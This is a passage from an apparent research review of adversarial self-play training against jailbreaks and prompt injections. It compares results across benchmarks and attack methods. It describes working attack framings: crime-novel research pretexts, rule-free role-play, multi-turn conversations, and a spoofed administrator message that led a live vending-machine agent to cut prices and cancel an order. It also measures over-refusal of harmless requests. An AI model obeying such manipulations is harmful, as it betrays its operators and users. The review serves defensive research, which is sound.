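CoER saves a checkpoint of each player every 10 updates but has room for only four old opponents on each side. One place goes to a new candidate until it has played at least 32 scored games in each of seven task areas. The others go to checkpoints chosen at random, with weights that depend on their average reward S:

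weight = S − (lowest S among the candidates) + 0.01

Candidates with average rewards of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 would get weights of 0.21, 0.11 and 0.01, so their chances of selection in a single draw would be about 64%, 33% and 3%. When there are many candidates, CoER first discards the weaker half.

CoER's rule favours opponents that are strong on average, whereas AlphaStar's favours those that the current player loses to. The difference matters when the defender forgets how to stop an old attacker's one unusual trick. That attacker's average reward may be low because the trick failed for most of training, so CoER would probably drop it. AlphaStar's rule would give it more games if it was still in the league and somebody had measured its new success rate. CoER's averages also come from games against different opponents, so an old attacker may look strong only because it played against weak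 defenders. Zhang and colleagues describe their score as a heuristic and say they have not fully tested how sensitive the results are to such settings.

Running old opponents also takes hardware. CoER's co-training used 56 GPUs, 16 of them only to run old attackers and defenders. ARLAS trains small adapters on top of a shared base model, so old attackers take little storage, but generating their attacks still takes compute.

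Adding opponents doesn't help much if they all have the same weakness. If the novel worked on all nine defenders, an attacker could collapse into writing novels every time, as it would against one defender. This is a particular concern when the models share a developer, because they may also share training data, methods and blind spots. GPT-Red's defenders are all OpenAI models, and its attacker started from one of them. When Wallace and colleagues took attacks from its training and replayed them on other GPT versions, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. Those models evidently shared some weaknesses with the ones the attacker had trained against, although the nine-defender experiment showed differences too.

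ARLAS and CoER draw on an even narrower range of opponents, because in both, the attacker and defender start from the same base model. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that attackers built on other models could expose weaknesses that theirs miss. Openly available models from several developers would provide more varied opponents, but neither ARLAS nor CoER compares a mixed population with one from a single family.

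## Robustness to attackers never met in training

Varied opponents give a defender better practice, but after release it will meet attackers unlike any of them. Tests of robustness to these new attackers differ mainly in how far the attacker can adapt to the finished defender. The table lists five kinds of test, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Test | What the attacker can adapt to the finished defender |
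|---|---|
| Stored benchmarks | Nothing, because the prompts already exist |
| Ready-made attack methods | Each prompt, by following a fixed procedure |
| Attacker models trained elsewhere | Each prompt, if they can see the replies, using skills learned on other defenders |
| People | Their prompts, their tactics and the weakness they go after |
| A new attacker trained against the finished defender | Its whole strategy, because its weights change |

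The order is approximate, since a poorly trained attacker model can do worse than a good ready-made method. Even so, a low failure rate on stored prompts is weak evidence of how a defender will do on the harder tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reported that strong adaptive attacks got past existing defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

Results for MAGIC, the method of Wen and colleagues, depended heavily on the test. Its 7-billion-parameter defender failed on 5.5% of HarmBench's stored jailbreaks, but on 35.6% of HarmBench requests when a ready-made method wrote new attacks against it. Part of this gap comes from using different graders. GPT-4o graded responses to the new attacks, while the classifier Qwen3Guard graded responses to the stored ones and seems to have been more lenient. On undisguised HarmBench requests, GPT-4o recorded a failure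 rate of 13.4% and Qwen3Guard recorded 1.9%.

### Stored benchmarks

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, AdvGRPO and MAGIC all have published results for a defender that started as Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives the model's failure rate before training, then after.

| Method | Who ran the test | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Liu and colleagues | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% → 41.1% | 36.3% → 36.3% |
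| Self-RedTeam | Wen and colleagues | 70.1% → 44.2% | 32.7% → 32.3% |
| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 85.9% → 31.7% | 39.3% → 25.7% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% |
| MAGIC | Wen and colleagues | 70.1% → 19.8% | 32.7% → 4.3% |

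The teams used different judges, so the change within a row means more than a difference between rows.

Every method helped a good deal on WildJailbreak. But Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC all took their training seeds from WildJailbreak's plain requests, so only the disguises in the test were new to their defenders. AdvGRPO took its harmful requests from a separate list, AdvBench, so WildJailbreak is a fairer test of that method. DAN's hand-written jailbreaks come from a different source, and many of them ask the model to play a character without rules. DAN is therefore the better test of robustness to unfamiliar attacks, and the results on it vary much more.

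Wen and colleagues' test supports Paulus and colleagues' finding that Self-RedTeam's published 7-billion-parameter model barely improved on DAN. The two teams used different judges, so one unusual judge is less likely to explain the result. Wen and colleagues did find some improvement in the 14-billion-parameter model, from 17.3% to 13.6%, but Liu and colleagues had reported a larger one, from 21.7% to 10.6%.

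AdvGame did well on DAN with Qwen but not with Llama 3.1-8B. Paulus and colleagues report that Llama's failure rate fell from 58.6% to 6.4% on WildJailbreak, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on DAN. A developer who tested only on WildJailbreak would have thought the problem nearly solved. The same paper tested published Llama 3-8B models trained with circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, neither of which trains an attacker model. They failed on 1% and 0% of DAN's prompts, respectively, but both refused more harmless requests than AdvGame's defender. The circuit-breaker model answered 48.4% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, compared with 69.9% for AdvGame. The two were closer on XSTest (82.4% and 88.0%), so AdvGame's greater helpfulness does not fully explain its poor result on DAN.

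MAGIC has the best DAN results, and they hold for Llama too, where the rate fell from 51.7% to 5.0%. These results call for some caution because Qwen3Guard supplied both the training reward and the grades. Also, before co-training began, MAGIC's attacker was trained on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a harmful request, including role-play, so DAN's style may not have been very new to the defender.

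Results also vary by chance more than these single figures show. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their full recipe with three random seeds and got average failure rates of 21.8% on WildJailbreak (standard deviation 5.4 points) and 22.9% on DAN (5.8 points). The difference between their two attackers on DAN (25.7% and 24.0%) is far smaller than the standard deviation there. When they skipped the attacker's early training against GPT-4.1, the average on WildJailbreak rose to 32.1% and the standard deviation to 16.9 points, so a lucky run without that training could easily have beaten an unlucky run of the full recipe.

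### Does the attacker have to keep learning?

The difference between a co-trained defender and the original model includes effects that any safety training would have had. A better baseline is the same model given similar training against an attacker that does not learn. Liu and colleagues made this comparison with their 14-billion-parameter model, using stored attacks, both with and without the supervised examples of ordinary conversation.

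| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench, disguised | Disguised harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 98.3% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 95.5% |
| Stored attacks, with supervised examples | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play, with supervised examples | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 96.9% |

Without the supervised examples, self-play was clearly better on all three sets of attacks, including DAN. When the examples were included, it kept a good part of its lead on WildJailbreak but had no lead on DAN. Liu and colleagues recommend the version with the examples, because the model becomes much worse at conversation without them. Whether self-play helps against unfamiliar jailbreaks therefore seems to depend on what else is in the training.

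Liu and colleagues summarise the last two rows as an additional 17.33% improvement in robustness. This figure averages the relative changes in eleven measures, and about half of it comes from the failure rate on undisguised requests in WildGuardTest, which fell from 0.3% to zero and so counts as a 100% improvement. The lead on disguised requests is real, but the average is not a good measure of it.

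Paulus and colleagues used a different kind of fixed attacker, one that learned only the output format. Letting this attacker learn to attack halved the defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak and lowered it on DAN from 15.0% to 10.3%. The DAN result is encouraging, but the 4.7-point drop is smaller than the standard deviation that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured for their own method.

MAGIC's results complicate the picture. Wen and colleagues trained several versions of their 7-billion-parameter defender and measured refusals of harmless requests alongside failures.

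| Training | Failure rate, WildJailbreak | Disguised harmless requests answered | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Learning attacker that had not studied examples | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full method has the highest failure rate of the four kinds of training. The defender trained without an attacker failed less often, but it did so by refusing half of all harmless requests that looked suspicious. The defender trained against a frozen attacker also failed less often than the full method, and it refused nearly a fifth of XSTest's harmless requests.

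Wen and colleagues conclude that the full method has the best balance, which seems fair. Training against a learning attacker mostly improved the defender's sense of when not to refuse. This may be because MAGIC also rewards the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request, so an attacker that keeps learning keeps finding harmless prompts that the defender wrongly refuses. Comparing methods on attack success alone could therefore miss the main benefit of co-training, or even make it look like a loss.

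OpenAI's comparison concerns prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model against each of three attackers, and self-play produced a more robust defender than either of the two fixed attackers did (see the section on cycling). The result is more convincing because one of the fixed attackers could test its drafts and so adapt its attacks to the current defender by trial and error. Letting the attacker learn from one task to the next apparently improved the defender's robustness beyond what searching within each task achieved.

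### Ready-made attack methods

A ready-made attack method keeps changing the prompt for a harmful request until the defender complies or the budget runs out. In PAIR, a language model writes an attack, reads the defender's reply and revises. TAP does the same along several branches and drops the weak ones. GCG uses the defender's weights to search for an odd string of text that makes it comply, so outsiders can't run it directly on a model whose weights are private. All three adapt their prompts to the trained defender, but none gets better at attacking from one request to the next.

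The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench for Qwen2.5-7B and defenders trained from it.

| Who ran the test | Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Paulus and colleagues | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Wen and colleagues | Original | 44.4% | 63.8% | 43.9% |
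| Wen and colleagues | Self-RedTeam | 31.9% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| Wen and colleagues | MAGIC | 25.3% | 35.6% | 11.3% |

All of the trained defenders resisted all three attack methods better than the original model did, which is better evidence of general robustness than the results on any of the stored benchmarks. AdvGame's results against PAIR and TAP stand out because its defender failed on 4.7% of HarmBench's stored jailbreaks and only a few percentage points more often against these adaptive attacks.

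The exception is GCG, against which AdvGame's defender did no better than Self-RedTeam's. AdvGame trains only on readable attacks, unlike GCG's strings. Its defender still failed less than half as often against GCG as the original model, so some of what it learned carried over to a very different kind of attack. Paulus and colleagues suggest stopping such strings with a filter for improbable text.

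The size of Self-RedTeam's improvement depends on who measures it. Liu and colleagues found that PAIR's attack success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5%, a relative drop of 39%. Wen and colleagues measured a relative drop of 28%, and Paulus and colleagues measured 17%. A method's developers have more reason than their rivals to find good settings for it, so the true figure could lie anywhere in this range.

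These tests should also check for over-refusal. With Llama, the GRPO version of AdvGame reduced attack success rates to 7.6% for PAIR, 8.4% for TAP and 9.4% for GCG, all lower than with the version Paulus and colleagues prefer. But the resulting model answered only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests.

Newer attack methods are harder to resist. AutoDAN develops jailbreak prompts by keeping and varying the ones that work best. Wen and colleagues found that it broke the original Qwen model on 47.8% of requests and MAGIC's defender on 24.4%. For a later version, AutoDAN-Turbo, the figures were 75.0% and 54.7%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested for comparison, did worse than MAGIC's small defender against PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN, but AutoDAN-Turbo broke it on only 35.0% of requests.

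#### Conversations

The weakest results are for attacks spread over several messages. In X-Teaming, GPT-4o plans a conversation and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model carries it out. Liu and colleagues tested this method on Self-RedTeam's defenders, which had trained only on single messages.

| Size of model | Original | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 88% | 62% |
| 7 billion | 88% | 80% |
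| 14 billion | 76% | 66% |

Attackers succeeded on 62% to 80% of requests, so the defenders did not resist much, although the paper describes this result as strong robustness to single- and multi-turn attacks. Only the smallest model improved substantially, and it isn't clear why.

Wen and colleagues ran X-Teaming with ten strategies for each request. At least one strategy worked for 94.9% of requests against the original 7-billion-parameter model, 89.9% against Self-RedTeam's defender and 85.4% against MAGIC's. Individual attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against the original model, 50.4% against Self-RedTeam's defender and 43.0% against MAGIC's, so a single attack was about as likely to break Self-RedTeam's defender as the original model.

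If each attack on MAGIC's defender had an independent 43.0% chance of success, at least one of ten attacks would succeed on 99.6% of requests, rather than the observed 85.4%. The successes must be concentrated on certain requests, while roughly one request in seven resisted all ten strategies. The defender seems to have learned to refuse some topics however the conversation reaches them, but an attacker who keeps trying will still almost always succeed on the rest.

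### Attacker models trained elsewhere

An attacker trained against one model can often break others. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker against a fixed GPT-4.1, then tested it on three models absent from its training. Each cell gives the attack success rate first on AdvBench, the source of the attacker's training requests, and then on HarmBench.

| Target | One message | Conversation of up to five turns |
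|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (training target) | 79.1% / 79.5% | 90.0% / 91.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 77.5% / 67.5% | 90.8% / 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.6% / 61.0% | 92.5% / 88.5% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 69.1% / 68.5% | 88.3% / 86.0% |

The attacker's success rate fell somewhat with single messages and very little in conversations, where it could read each reply and adjust. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with SEMA, which writes its whole side of the conversation in advance. SEMA did at least as well on two of the three unseen models with AdvBench's requests, but worse on all three with HarmBench's (71.5% to 79.5%). Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that adapting turn by turn helps an attacker with requests unlike those it trained on, which fits these results.

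This attacker used a narrow strategy, usually presenting its request as research for a crime novel. The same framing works on models from four developers, which suggests that ordinary safety training leaves many of the same gaps regardless of developer. But none of these targets had trained against a learning attacker, so the results are better evidence about attackers than about co-trained defenders.

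In a more direct test, Paulus and colleagues gave AdvGame's trained attacker ten tries at each HarmBench request against several defenders, including Self-RedTeam's and those from two other versions of AdvGame. The versions differ in the learning algorithm, so each defender had trained with a different attacker.

| Defender | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.6% | 34.4% |
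| Self-RedTeam | 40.9% | 15.9% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 23.8% | 4.2% |
| AdvGame with IPO | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| AdvGame with DPO (trained with this attacker) | 11.3% | 9.7% |

Self-RedTeam trained its defenders only against their own attacks. They resisted an attacker not used in training better than the original models did, by about a quarter with Qwen and by more than half with Llama, but the Llama defender also refused more than a quarter of disguised harmless requests. With Qwen, this attacker succeeded about as often as TAP.

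Perhaps more surprisingly, the defender trained with IPO, a close relative of DPO, did about as well as the DPO defender, even though it had never trained with this attacker. If the DPO defender had merely memorised the patterns of the attacker it trained with, the IPO defender should have been much easier to break. However, the two attackers started from the same model, used the same seeds and were scored by the same judge, so they may have learned to write similar attacks.

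The gap was larger in Wang and colleagues' ARLAS experiment, described in the previous section. Their defender trained without a population leaked information in 10% of episodes against its own training partner, but in 41% against the stronger attacker from the other run. Both attackers again came from the same base model. A training partner's success rate can therefore be a poor estimate of another attacker's, even a closely related one's.

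#### GPT-Red outside its training environments

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on systems that were not part of its training. One was a live agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, talking to customers, setting prices and ordering stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on, then let it attack the real one. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The attack on the live agent used false information to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

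In another exercise, GPT-Red had to make a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini leak private data in ten new scenarios. Wallace and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.5, the model it was trained from, in the same set-up. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones. The skills GPT-Red learned in training carry over to new targets, so it is also a demanding test for defenders.

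### GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections generated by GPT-Red, and reports the strongest results of any developer in this literature. They are not quite results about co-training, because GPT-Red trained with other defenders and finished before GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks. In terms of the four arrangements in the background section, GPT-5.6 is closer to a defender trained on an unusually good collection of attacks.

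Some of the tests use stored attacks. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the entire coding-agent domain. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in every held-out set, and 89% in the best case.

The attacks behind those figures were selected from the most successful ones, so ordinary attacks would presumably fail more often. Wallace and colleagues also say that wrong labels and ambiguous tasks sometimes make a perfect score impossible. Even allowing for this, a substantial share of strong attacks worked in the sets with the lowest scores. The tasks were new, but the attacker was the same one used to train the model.

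The results on direct injections are better. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That figure must come from a different mixture of attacks, because if even 2% of them had imitated the defender's reasoning, a 4.1% failure rate on those alone would have pushed the total above 0.05%. The average failure rate can be very low even when the rate is much higher on the attacks that somebody would actually choose.

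Five of the six direct-injection benchmarks consist of attacks from GPT-Red. The sixth, Tensor Trust, comes from an online game in which people tried to break each other's defences. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust.

To test models against an active attacker, OpenAI recreated the scenarios of a public competition in indirect prompt injection. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, but it could query each model and revise its attacks before submitting them. Its success rate fell with each successive model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues point out that a real attacker would also have to get past safeguards outside the model, which the test did not include.

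The 4% is an average over attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once in about a third of scenarios. More likely, a few scenarios are easy to break and most are nearly impossible, in which case extra attempts would add less. The rate per scenario would be more useful to somebody deciding whether to trust an agent with a mailbox.

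GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in much more than its exposure to GPT-Red. It is more capable and its training is newer throughout, so some of the improvement might have happened without GPT-Red. Training a second GPT-5.6 without GPT-Red's attacks would settle this, but would be expensive. The smaller experiment with three kinds of attacker gives some reason to think the attacks helped, because its defenders differed only in their opponents. Wallace and colleagues report no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. All of these figures come from OpenAI itself.

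### People

Wallace and colleagues also use OpenAI's recreated competition to compare GPT-Red with people. They report that GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and human red-teamers did so in 13%. By this measure, a strong attacker model is a harder test than people are. But the scenarios and goals were fixed in advance, and somebody also had to choose the target in the vending-machine attack. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

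GPT-5.6 also resisted all of the stored attacks that people had written for the competition, as an earlier section reported. This result still belongs with the stored benchmarks because nobody could change an attack after seeing it fail. The same applies to DAN and Tensor Trust. A person attacking GPT-5.6 directly would start out knowing that the old attacks no longer work.

### A new attacker for a finished defender

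In the hardest test, the tester freezes the defender and trains an attacker against it from scratch, for as long as compute allows. The table gives a rough idea of how much this training can change the result. It shows the success rates of AdvGRPO's attackers against GPT-4.1 on AdvBench before and after Bullwinkel and colleagues trained them against that model.

| Attacker | Before training | After training |
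|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one message | 15.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one message | 23.3% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, conversation | 59.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, one message | 0% | 79.1% |

Before training, the reasoning model tended to recognise its task and censor its output. A tester who used only the untrained model would have concluded that GPT-4.1 was perfectly safe against it. The self-censorship stopped after about ten training steps. By comparison, among models that had only had their refusals removed, the best single-message attacker succeeded 22.5% of the time.

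Most of what these attackers learned about GPT-4.1 also worked on other models, so a borrowed attacker is probably nearly as good a test as a new one for ordinary models, which share many weaknesses. This is less safe to assume for a co-trained defender. The attacker it trained with has already found the common tricks, so its remaining weaknesses may be specific to it, and another attacker would be unlikely to find them without training against that defender.

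OpenAI has already done something close to this test. GPT-Red's opponents included finished models that had trained on attacks from its forerunners, and Wallace and colleagues report that by the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly all the models it faced. Models that had trained against one generation's attacker lost that advantage once a stronger attacker had trained against them. So far, GPT-5.6 has faced an attacker that could query it but had not trained against it. OpenAI plans to train the next GPT-Red against GPT-5.6, and the new attacker's success rate against that model would be much more informative than the 4%.
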